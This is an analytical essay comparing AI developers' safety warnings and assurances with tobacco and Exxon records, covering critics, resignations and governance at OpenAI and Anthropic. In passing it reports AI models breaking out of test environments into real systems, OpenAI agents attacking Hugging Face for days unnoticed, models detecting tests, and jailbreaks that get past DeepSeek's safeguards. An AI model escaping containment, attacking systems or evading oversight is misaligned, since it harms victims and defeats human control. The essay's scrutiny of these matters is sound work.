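Anthropic is the extreme case, and the second premise is false of much of the industry. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, now runs his own AI company. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists his estimate of the chance of catastrophe as below 0.01%, at least a thousand times lower than Amodei's. The same list gives 10–30% for Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX makes the Grok models. Lichtenberg (2025) describes a split between "the Nvidia camp and the Anthropic camp"; Nvidia is the main supplier of AI chips. Some investors are unmoved too. In *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026), Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, told Axios that he worried far less about the end of humanity than about an operational failure like CrowdStrike's faulty software update, which wiped out much of that company's market value.

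The same company can also warn about one product and deny the dangers of another. Google DeepMind's chief executive signed the 2023 statement. But in early 2026, experts for Google's YouTube and for Meta argued in a lawsuit over addictive design that the evidence of harm was too weak. Kayser-Bril rightly recognises this as the old tobacco argument.

A company that warns of a danger does not necessarily support laws against it. Belshaw, in *AIs and alignment with human values*, quotes a writer who accuses OpenAI of lobbying for lighter regulation while publicly calling for government involvement. That accusation is second-hand, but the campaign money is on record. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*, reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political fund that supports AI regulation, and that opposing funds received money from OpenAI's investors. The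 investors' money is not OpenAI's own, but it shows that the company's warnings did not persuade all its owners to want stricter laws.

### Three suspicious readings of the warnings

Critics who distrust the warnings offer three explanations, which are easy to run together although they predict different conduct.

One reason a company might announce a danger is that it advertises the product's power. A business might expect a model that could end civilisation to be good at accounting as well. As The State of AI put it, "Danger is a power claim". There is some experimental support for this. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) showed people in the United States and Britain five news items about AI and then asked what they thought it could do. In two of the experiments, people who had read about existential risk rated AI's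 capability to cause a catastrophe about a quarter of a point higher, on a five-point scale, than people who had read nothing. The effect is small and concerns only the ability to do harm. Hoes and Gilardi did not test whether anyone became keener to buy the product.

Other evidence suggests that fear is bad for business. Gioino cites 2026 polls in which nearly half of American adults under 30 said AI does more harm than good, and more than three-quarters of Americans said they trusted it only sometimes or rarely. She thinks Amodei makes this worse by constantly linking AI with safety, much as an airline would by advertising how seldom it crashes. Amodei blames the industry for not delivering enough of the benefits it promised. The polls don't show which of them is right. People's use of AI also kept rising while their trust in it fell.

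Kayser-Bril prefers the second explanation, that talk of future catastrophe distracts from present harm. In early 2023, he recalls, European politicians negotiating the AI Act were concerned with discrimination, false information and deepfakes. Then Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, which none of them observed, and the statement on extinction followed in May. By September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the warning about extinction and praising voluntary rules that AI companies had drawn up. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives conspired. He thinks they probably saw that the story worked and kept telling it.

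Hoes and Gilardi tested whether reading about existential risk distracts people from present harms, in experiments with 10,800 participants in all. It did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In one experiment, people rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result on the edge of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, but a larger experiment did not reproduce it. In every group, people considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

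This is good evidence against the claim that warnings make the public forget about bias and deepfakes, but Kayser-Bril is talking about politicians. A legislature has limited time, so one subject can displace another without changing anyone's opinion of either. His chronology is consistent with such displacement, but also with politicians having listened to scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who began campaigning about existential risk in the same year.

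The third explanation is regulatory capture. If lawmakers believe that AI is extremely dangerous, they may trust only a few large companies with it. When Anthropic reported in November 2025 that it had stopped a cyberattack carried out largely by AI, LeCun accused it of scaring people so that openly available models would be "regulated out of existence". Meta, his employer at the time, released such models, so he had an interest too.

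Karpf (2026) makes a more careful version of this criticism in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He believes that Amodei means what he writes, but objects that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares, and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf thinks Amodei wants the government to impose Anthropic's existing practices on everyone and otherwise let the industry regulate itself. The claim about self-regulation is somewhat unfair, because Amodei asked for government requirements and international agreements. But a company in the lead does have less to lose when everyone slows down together.

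That fact is consistent with both the capture explanation and the innocent one. A company that sincerely feared a race would also refuse to slow down alone, since a less careful competitor would overtake it, and would ask for rules that bind everyone. A better test is whether the company supports a rule that would hurt it more than its competitors.

### Alexander's reply

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calls all three explanations "clearly false". The essayist makes three arguments.

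Some of the experts who warn of the danger have nothing to sell. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented work at large AI conferences, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. And 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger. Several people have given up or risked a great deal of money to do the same, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company.

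This refutes the idea that AI companies invented the fear. The figures are not enough to support Alexander's stronger claim that outsiders are "just as concerned" as insiders, because they do not compare outsiders with company staff. Some outsiders are also skeptical. Newport, a computer scientist, writes that he and many colleagues without ties to Silicon Valley do not believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent by themselves. A survey of opinion also does not show that the opinion is right. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts knew little about the main ideas in AI safety, which makes their opinions less informative, whether or not they are worried.

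Alexander next argues that the leaders who warn now were already warning when they had no company to promote. In October 2013, when he did not work in technology, Amodei took part in a long debate about the risks of superintelligence. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said in an interview that he worked mainly on safety and hoped that AI developers could learn to cooperate. These remarks are hard to explain as preparation for a share sale in 2026.

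The argument works for Amodei, but it does not extend to everyone who signs a warning. Alexander himself cites a *New Yorker* account of a 2017 presentation at OpenAI on how to avoid a catastrophic arms race. The adviser who gave the presentation said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. An early record of concern also shows only that a belief is sincere. If the belief has since become profitable, the profit may still affect which remedies look sensible to the person who holds it.

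Finally, Alexander argues that if these were corporate plots, they would be "incredibly dumb". The polls and the history of airline advertising lend him some support. But companies can adopt foolish strategies, and it is not obviously foolish to tell business customers that AI is dangerous and that your company is the careful one.

Alexander's reply answers people who think the fear is fake well, but it hardly addresses Karpf's argument, because Karpf had already conceded that Amodei's fear is real. Some of the people Alexander cites are also hostile to the companies he is defending against the charge of plotting. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, agreed with the company that AI could be catastrophic but accused it of "gambling with our lives". The signatories of a November 2026 statement against Anthropic made a similar complaint.

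### Warnings and assurances

Coxon and Anthropic agree about the danger but disagree about the company, and these are separate matters. A warning is a claim about the product, for example that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. An assurance is a claim that the company handles the product responsibly. Safety-washing means overstating a contribution to safety, which an assurance can do. A warning alone may be exaggerated or insincere, but it cannot be safety-washing because it doesn't credit the company with any contribution.

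The argument at the start of this section compares tobacco companies' denials with AI companies' warnings. Both are claims about products, but the argument's conclusion covers "safety claims" in general. The comparison does show that a company such as Anthropic is not campaigning to cast doubt on the dangers of AI, but it doesn't address companies' assurances about their own conduct. In their 1954 advertisement, the cigarette companies cast doubt on the hazard and also promised to put people's health before every other consideration. That promise would have been just as empty if they had admitted that smoking causes cancer.

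OpenAI's record shows how much the two claims can differ. Its chief executive signed the 2023 warning, and three years later the company left out many of its usual safeguards in the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. This doesn't make the warning false, and if anything, the attack confirmed it.

AI companies also make assurances, often alongside their warnings. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's legal structure as consistent with its "commitment" to AI safety and responsibility. In an accompanying letter, the founders tell investors that they started Anthropic largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. On a podcast in February 2026, Amodei said he thought Anthropic did more for safety than other companies did, but nobody can verify that comparison without an agreed measure of safety. In his September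 essay, he also counted informing the public about risks among Anthropic's efforts. This makes the warning part of an assurance, and a critic can fairly ask how much the warning contributes.

Does candour about the danger make an assurance more believable? It should, a little, if the candour is costly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all companies are honest about safety, and that 90% of the honest ones would admit a serious hazard. If only 10% of the dishonest ones would do so, because an admission is ruinous, the probability that a company making one is honest is

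0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90%.

If admissions also win customers or favourable laws, more of the dishonest companies will make them. With 60% of them doing so, the probability falls to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%,

which is not much better than the 50% we started from. For a cigarette company in 1954 an admission would have been close to ruinous. For an AI company in 2026 it has both costs and benefits, so it should persuade us much less than it would have from a tobacco executive. And an honest company can still be wrong about how good its precautions are.

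People may give more credit than this. *From Product Disclosure to Brand Trust* reports an experiment with food brands in which a company volunteered a fault in one product. People then trusted a different product from the same brand more than they did when the company had only praised itself, though they were not clearly more willing to buy it. An AI company that admits a danger could likewise gain trust in its assurances about other things, but the experiment is only suggestive, because a fault in a packaged food is very different from a risk of human extinction.

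A company's warning about a danger also makes its assurance of safety more valuable, since nobody would pay extra for a careful supplier of a harmless product. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reported that businesses provided about 80% of Anthropic's revenue, and Amodei has told Fortune that businesses "value trust and reliability". He is selling them that assurance, and he explains why they need it when he warns about the danger. The warning can be perfectly honest, but customers still have to find out whether the assurance is sound, just as a locksmith's customers have to check the locks even if what he says about burglars is true.

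When Cooper asked Amodei about the charge of "safety theater" on *60 Minutes*, Amodei replied that people could already verify some of what Anthropic said and that the rest would depend on the future. This is a fair answer about the company's warnings, since nobody can check a forecast in advance, but a weaker one about assurances that it ran a test, kept a safeguard on or delayed a release, because those are claims about the past.

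Campaigners against smoking put much of their effort into overcoming denial, because governments would not act until they accepted that cigarettes were deadly. Critics still have to overcome denial from LeCun and from Meta's and YouTube's experts in court. But when a company warns of extinction in its own prospectus, more proof that AI is dangerous doesn't help its critics, and may even help the company promote its reputation for care.

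## What tobacco and oil companies knew and what AI developers know

People who accuse a company of safety-washing usually suspect that it knows better than what it says publicly. Tobacco and oil companies did, and their critics proved it mainly by comparing what the companies published with what they wrote in private. But "knowing better" can mean at least four things, and proving one does not prove the others.

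A company may know that its statement is false, like a cigarette company that denies nicotine is addictive after its own research has shown that it is. It may know that harm is likely without saying anything false, like a carmaker that keeps quiet about its engineers' warning that the fuel tank tends to catch fire in a crash. Or it may imply that it knows its product is safe when it has no idea, like a toymaker that prints "safe for babies" on an untested toy.

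A company may also avoid finding out whether its product is harmful. Court filings that became public in November 2025 allege that Meta dropped a study in 2020 after early results suggested that people felt less depressed and anxious when they stopped using Facebook for a week. This would be an example if managers dropped the study because they did not want to learn more. Meta says the study's method was flawed.

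A company that calls a toy safe while knowing that it is a choking hazard deserves more blame than one that says so without testing it. But a baby can choke either way, and some laws punish misleading statements regardless of what the speaker knew. A critic needs a document or a witness to prove that a company lied about what it believed, but can prove that it implied more than it knew just by showing that it lacked the evidence.

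### What cigarette companies wrote in private

The best proof that an industry lied is in the tobacco companies' files. In August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler decided the US government's civil racketeering case against the main cigarette companies in a 1,683-page opinion (UCSF Industry Documents Library, *The RICO case turns 10 today*, 2016). She found that the companies had carried out a scheme to defraud smokers in most of the areas the government alleged (Kessler, *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, 2006).

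She compared the companies' internal documents with their public statements. ASH's *Endgame Training Course* quotes her finding that the companies recognised internally that smoking causes disease and death but "publicly denied, distorted, and minimized the hazards of smoking for decades". SourceWatch's *The U.S. Government's racketeering case against Big Tobacco* lists her finding that they concealed and suppressed research on addiction, including from the Surgeon General. CNNMoney (2006) reported her view that the companies knew nicotine was addictive and were still denying it, despite Philip Morris's partial admission in 1997.

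Tobacco companies began deceiving the public before the science on smoking was settled. Kessler found that the evidence against smoking grew between 1953 and 1964, but that scientists reached a consensus only with the Surgeon General's report. In those years the companies recognised the growing evidence internally and jointly denied it in public. A cigarette company in 1955 could truthfully have said that scientists still disagreed, but it misled people by describing the evidence as much weaker than its own staff thought it was.

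The lawyers who helped direct the industry's joint research could also avoid finding out by declining any study whose result might hurt the companies in court.

### What Exxon's scientists projected

In 2017 the Harvard researchers Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes compared 187 documents from Exxon, Mobil and ExxonMobil, dated between 1977 and 2014. About 80% of the internal documents and 83% of the peer-reviewed papers acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by people. Only 12% of the advertorials did, while 81% expressed doubt.

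Classifying texts involves some judgment, so a later study, *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023), tested the company's temperature projections. It covered 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers by the company's scientists. Twelve of these texts, dated between 1977 and 2003, contained a total of 16 projections. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of the projections and had taken the other four from other researchers.

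The study used two tests to compare each projection with the warming that followed. The first measured warming per decade, and 10 of the 16 projections were statistically consistent with observations. The second measured warming relative to the change in radiative forcing, the extra heat that greenhouse gases trap, and 12 were consistent. This way, a wrong guess about how much fuel people would burn did not count against a projection. On average, the company's projections implied 0.20 ± 0.04°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19 ± 0.03°C for 18 projections by academic and government scientists.

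Supran and colleagues also calculated a skill score, which compares a projection's error with the error of someone who predicted no warming at all:

skill = 1 − (error of the projection) / (error of predicting no change).

A projection that is off by 0.1°C has a skill of 67% if assuming no change in temperature would have been off by 0.3°C. The company's 16 projections also averaged 67%, and those by independent scientists averaged 69%. The projections that NASA's James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66% on warming over time.

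ExxonMobil's public statements were much less confident than its scientists had been.

| What ExxonMobil said in public | What the company's scientists had reported |
|---|---|
| In 2000, that science could not yet confirm any significant warming from fossil fuels | Projections whose range of uncertainty excluded no human-caused warming |
| In 2004, that uncertainty still limited judgments about the human role in recent climate change | Eleven documents from 1979–1985, whose median estimate was that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000 |
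| In 2015, that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450 | A 1982 projection that implied 1.3°C more warming at 600 |

Even so, the study doesn't show that Exxon had a secret, because five of the twelve documents were peer-reviewed papers that anyone could read, and academic scientists knew as much as the company did. An accurate forecast also doesn't prove what the forecaster believed, since some forecasts turn out right by luck. Better evidence of belief is that company scientists told their managers to expect warming and gave a range of uncertainty about as wide as other scientists did. Rex Tillerson, the chief executive who made the 2015 statement, may never have seen the 1982 projection, so the contrast shows that the company had the information but not that he was lying. Supran and Oreskes disclose that they have advised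 on some of the lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns to sell oil shares.

ExxonMobil rejects the conclusion. It objected that the 2017 study had grouped Exxon with Mobil, a separate company until 1999. Supran and Oreskes replied in 2020 that each company had misled the public. The objection does not affect the statements in the table, because they all came from the merged company. After the 2023 study, ExxonMobil said that people who talk about how "Exxon knew" are wrong in their conclusions.

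ExxonMobil has also won in court. New York's attorney general accused it of telling investors that it planned for one future cost of climate regulation while using another internally. In December 2019, after a trial, Justice Barry Ostrager ruled that the state had not proved any material misstatement that would have misled a reasonable investor. He added that he was not absolving the company of responsibility for contributing to climate change. The case did not address whether its executives had misled the public about climate science.

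### What AI developers admit

Cigarette and oil companies claimed to know less than they did, whereas critics of AI safety claims mostly suspect developers of claiming to know more than they do. AI has no equivalent of the climate science that Exxon's staff helped produce. Bommasani and colleagues call AI's scientific foundations immature and note that the field lacks a rigorous science of evaluation. Nobody, inside or outside the companies, has established whether developers will be able to control much more capable models.

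AI developers have admitted many times that their safety measures can fail. In a joint paper in July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other organisations recommended reading models' written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, but wrote that this method, like every other known way of overseeing AI, misses some misbehaviour. In September 2025, DeepSeek acknowledged in *Nature* that people could trick its R1 model into giving dangerous instructions, such as plans for making explosives, and that further training could undo a public model's safeguards.

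Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, admitted on X in September 2026 that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people, and that they were not clearly on track to have one. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported his post. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was less specific. In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduced the same month, he wrote that the uncertainty of AI progress must not become "an excuse for recklessness" and that racing forward at all costs seems absurd to anyone who has taken in the stakes.

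DeepSeek's admission was about a model that people could already download, and Hubinger's was about a kind of AI that does not yet exist. But together they rule out the simplest version of the tobacco comparison, in which AI companies privately know that their methods are inadequate and publicly deny it.

### What they could still hide

A company can deceive people without having a settled answer about whether its product is harmful, as cigarette companies did in the 1950s. An AI developer could do the same by hiding an alarming test result, an accident or its staff's private fears.

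AI accidents have become public fairly quickly so far. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart in the summer of 2026 that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems. Cigarette companies, by contrast, kept their research on addiction to themselves for decades. But Hugging Face, the victim in OpenAI's case, had already disclosed the breach, so to hide its involvement OpenAI would have had to keep quiet while Hugging Face investigated. An accident with no outside victim would be much easier to hide.

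Test results are harder to judge. Companies publish many unflattering ones, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures on how often their models suspect they are being tested, which is evidence that the companies are not simply avoiding learning about problems. But system cards mostly describe released models, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face included a model that OpenAI had not released.

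The closest AI equivalent to the tobacco industry's internal documents came from Meta. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of internal guidelines that allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called those passages erroneous and said it had removed them. The company had approved in writing a harmful practice that it would never have advertised. But the guidelines don't show that Meta had researched a danger and hidden the findings, and they are unrelated to what any company knows about losing control of AI.

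Scattered knowledge also makes it hard to say what a company "knows." Exxon circulated its 1982 projection widely among management in a briefing. At OpenAI, one team had the early warning about the message board, and another failed to grasp it. A lawyer could fairly say that OpenAI had the information. Failing to grasp such a warning is serious in a company working with dangerous technology, but it differs from deciding to hide the danger.

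### Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger

Employees who resign in protest are the people most likely to reveal what a company is hiding. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry and wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly."

Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before his shares in Anthropic would have vested (*Scoop*, 2026). That makes it hard to believe that he was promoting the company, but he could be sincere and still have nothing secret to reveal. He thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate for the pressure they were under but, as Stanciuc points out, he did not call it fake. He described researchers who saw the hazards clearly and carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

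Fortune (2026) reported that the journalist Taylor Lorenz complained that Coxon had given no "actual proof and receipts" of particular acts of negligence. This is a reasonable objection to the charge of negligence. Someone who thinks the whole enterprise is reckless has less need of an example, because the recklessness would lie in a plan that the companies announce openly. But if that is the charge, Coxon's testimony adds little to what outsiders could already work out.

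Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press. Hubinger responded on X the next day and agreed with Coxon. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said he believed Anthropic was trying its best. The fears of Anthropic's staff were therefore public. No cigarette company's head of research ever publicly confirmed a departing colleague's accusation within a day.

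Hubinger also said he considered today's models low-risk, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*. He was worried about future AI that could become far more capable by repeatedly improving itself. Readers who hear only about the 10% may wrongly conclude that Anthropic is selling a product its own staff consider deadly, while those who hear only "low-risk" may wrongly conclude that the staff are relaxed.

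Hubinger's estimate also differs in kind from Exxon's projections. Exxon's average projection was warming of 0.16°C to 0.24°C per decade, a range that excluded zero, and people could check it against measured temperatures. Hubinger's figure rests on his judgment and leaves up to a 90% chance that AI does not kill everyone within the decade. Other informed people disagree with it. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, responded to the same exchange by calling the probability of complete extinction too low to be worth discussing, while accepting that many other AI risks are likely to cause harm. If Anthropic had kept Hubinger's estimate to itself, it would have been wrong to hide an expert's opinion, but the cigarette companies hid more than that.

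Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) offers one good reason to think that insiders know more than they have published. It describes months of conversations with dozens of people at Anthropic and OpenAI who sounded increasingly frightened, and argues that it would be reckless to dismiss people who can see unreleased models. These people may well have seen something alarming. But they also work together and read the same arguments, so their fear is weaker evidence than the same number of independent observations would be. Outsiders would need to know what these people saw to judge whether it explains their fear.

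### David Robinson and the launch reports

David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI bears more directly on safety claims because his job was to write them. He had worked there for three and a half years and led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an October 2026 essay in *The Atlantic*, he called the company's culture broken.

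Robinson mainly criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a model, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. He called this trial and error and wrote that it "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the models become more capable, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He cited the attack on Hugging Face. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with layers of backup and slow planning so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, as quoted in Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026).

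Robinson, who was in charge of writing OpenAI's launch reports, described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices, not as conspirators. He complained that the company sprints from one launch to the next and takes less care than he thinks it needs to. That complaint could be right even if every number in the reports is accurate. But someone who read a dozen careful reports would naturally assume that the company was careful enough.

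OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was keeping its models from becoming more capable than it could safely manage. That week it had shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed its own safety tests. Cancelling a launch is expensive, so the tests evidently have some influence over what OpenAI releases.

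Others had resigned with warnings before Robinson and Coxon. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 saying that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 warning that the world was in peril. Fortune (2026) described Leike's post as nearly identical to Coxon's and said the main difference was that Coxon's reached far more people. Four resignations over two and a half years, from companies with thousands of employees, are too few to prove much. But the three people who described the problem all cited haste or competition, and they came from two competing companies. That makes a few bad managers a less plausible explanation than if all the complaints had come from one company.

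### Hidden danger or unearned confidence

Public evidence does not support the accusation that AI developers are hiding knowledge of a catastrophic danger. Their staff describe the danger on social media, and Anthropic described it in its prospectus. Nobody has produced an internal document in which a developer concludes that a model is likely to cause a catastrophe and decides to say otherwise.

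The lack of a document is weak evidence of innocence, though, because the industry is young. Suppose, with an invented number, that an incriminating file has a 5% chance of coming out each year. The chance that it is still secret after three years is

0.95³ ≈ 86%,

and after forty years it is about 13%. The cigarette companies made their plans in 1953, and most of their files stayed private for another four decades. AI employees talk more freely than tobacco employees did, but there are limits. Bot Mutiny also mentions reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information. TechCrunch reported no connection with Robinson's departure, but staff who hear about such dismissals may think twice before showing a document to anyone.

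The evidence supports the accusation that developers sometimes express more confidence than is justified, as long as the critic names a particular statement. OpenAI, for example, promised to make sure that its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage. Keeping that promise requires knowing how capable a model is and how much capability the company can manage, and nobody can reliably measure the second. Less than three months before the promise, OpenAI's agents had spent days attacking another company before anyone at OpenAI noticed. A critic can make this case without secret memos because OpenAI has published most of the evidence itself.

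The accusation of overconfidence doesn't apply equally to everyone. It would be odd to make it against Hubinger for writing that his employer has no plan. But Anthropic has said that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", and Coxon thinks that both it and OpenAI care more about beating their competitors. To settle that disagreement, outsiders would have to look at what Anthropic chose when safety and speed conflicted, rather than rely on either side's description.

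Coxon's strongest charge could apply even to an honest company. A company that truthfully says its product might kill everyone, admits it has no plan to prevent this, and keeps building it has not misled anybody. If this is wrong, it is wrong because it imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it.

OpenAI could have told Robinson that it delays or cancels launches when its tests find a problem, and that its tests and monitoring miss some problems. The cancelled launch is evidence for the first claim, and the attack on Hugging Face is evidence for the second. OpenAI's actual reply was more reassuring than its evidence supported.

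## Safety as a founding purpose and responsibility adopted under pressure

The cigarette companies published their "Frank Statement" in 1954 because smokers had read about lung cancer and were buying fewer cigarettes. In 1985, Chevron began its "People Do" advertisements, including the one about the butterfly preserve, for people who distrusted oil companies. Both industries had been selling their products for decades before they started to talk about responsibility in response to public complaints.

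OpenAI and Anthropic talked about safety before they had anything to sell, and without pressure from regulators or angry customers. OpenAI's founders announced it as a non-profit laboratory in December 2015 and warned how much damage AI could do if people built or used it badly. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, largely to develop AI more carefully.

Much of the industry fits neither pattern, so an argument from founding purpose covers two companies at most. Google was a search company for sixteen years before it bought DeepMind, whose founders already worried about AI safety and reportedly asked for an ethics board as a condition of the sale. Meta began as a social media company and published a safety framework in 2025, after promising one at a summit in Seoul. Elon Musk had warned about AI for years when he started xAI, but he said its purpose was to understand the universe.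 DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund.

### From the founders' motives to the company's claims

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The founders started the company to make AI safer.
2. That purpose still governs what the company does.
3. A company governed by that purpose does not overstate its contribution to safety.
4. So its safety claims deserve more trust than those of a company that took up responsibility under pressure.

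The first premise is strong for Anthropic, whose chief executive was discussing the risks years before he had a company to promote. Even some critics accept it. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes how Zarkesh joined Anthropic in 2024, led a research infrastructure team and left in the summer of 2026, partly out of doubt that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. Zarkesh still calls the founding premise sincere and believes the company selects for altruistic people.

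The same letter is a good argument against the third premise. If employees think their company is more likely than its competitors to do good, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and compromises on safety become easier to justify. They also have a reason to think badly of competitors, because their own racing is harder to defend if the others are responsible too. Zarkesh did not see the extent of this motivated reasoning until after leaving. A cigarette executive who exaggerated his concern for health presumably knew he was doing it for sales, whereas someone with a mission can exaggerate for its sake with a clear conscience.

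A founding purpose of safety also gives a company a reputation it can exploit, because recruits, customers and lawmakers trust it before they have checked anything. A good reputation normally helps to keep a company honest, since a company caught cheating loses future business. That restraint is weaker if the company's leaders think the next few years will decide everything, because they will have less use for a good reputation afterwards.

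Responsibility adopted under pressure can also be real. A carmaker that fits seat belts because the law requires them will keep fitting them no matter who runs the company. The trouble with the "Frank Statement" was that nobody could enforce it. The second premise therefore matters most, and testing it requires examining what has kept each company to its purpose.

### OpenAI's charter and its shareholders

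In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made an unusual promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any other "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to beating it to artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work). The typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. But OpenAI left itself to judge whether a competitor qualified, so it could avoid the obligation by deciding that none did.

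OpenAI changed its non-profit structure as its costs grew. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their returns. In October 2025 it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares. OpenAI said it restructured because it needed more capital than it had imagined and investors wanted ordinary shares.

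In OpenAI's restructuring, the non-profit foundation gave up almost three-quarters of the company's ownership, which Fortune (2026) wrongly described as control, but it kept the right to appoint the company's directors. Delaware's attorney general also obtained a condition that the directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, on safety and security questions. This is stricter than the ordinary duty to balance the two, and OpenAI accepted it while it needed officials not to oppose the restructuring. One of the firmest protections for OpenAI's founding purpose therefore came from outside pressure.

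Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, noticed another change in OpenAI's tax filings. According to BOOM, the filing for 2022 described OpenAI's mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". *Form 990* (2025), which covers 2024, gives the mission only as ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity".

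News coverage focused on the removal of "safely". That is probably the less important deletion, because the new wording is almost identical to the opening of the 2018 charter, which went on to discuss safety at length. OpenAI also removed the phrase about financial return, which would have been misleading now that the company has shareholders who expect a return. Removing it was therefore the more honest choice, but it is also good evidence that the company had moved away from what it set out to be.

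### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation as well. In its October 2026 prospectus, it gave its purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long term. Its directors have to balance that purpose against the financial interests of shareholders and the interests of others the company affects. Delaware law does not specify how much weight each should get, and only shareholders can sue over the balance, so people who fear a catastrophe but own no shares cannot. A company can also give up the status easily. xAI started as a public benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023 and had stopped being one by May 2024.

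Anthropic therefore added a second protection, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. It says the trust is meant to help ensure that managers balance the company's goals responsibly. Before selling shares to the public, it also planned a special share for its seven co-founders.

| Class of share | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
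| A | Public investors, co-founders and others | 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires | Yes |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| F | A company owned by the co-founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters, including the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

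Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each co-founder owns about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a charitable fund, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares, about 10% of them owned by the seven founders. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but the special share would still carry 50.1% of the vote. That share lapses if the number of founders in the arrangement stays below three for 90 days. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote it, its votes follow those of the public shareholders.

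The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August 2026 that Anthropic was preparing to give its founders extra voting power, which its leaders had never had before, to insulate them from outside shareholders. That is a reasonable aim for a company that may need to turn down profitable business. But the arrangement protects the founders' ability to act on their own judgment, so it protects the mission only while that judgment is good.

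The trust is supposed to be the check on that. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule it, and to him it looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. In October its four sitting trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. None of them is known mainly for work on AI safety, although Anthropic lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise it wants trustees to have.

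### How two older companies kept or lost their missions

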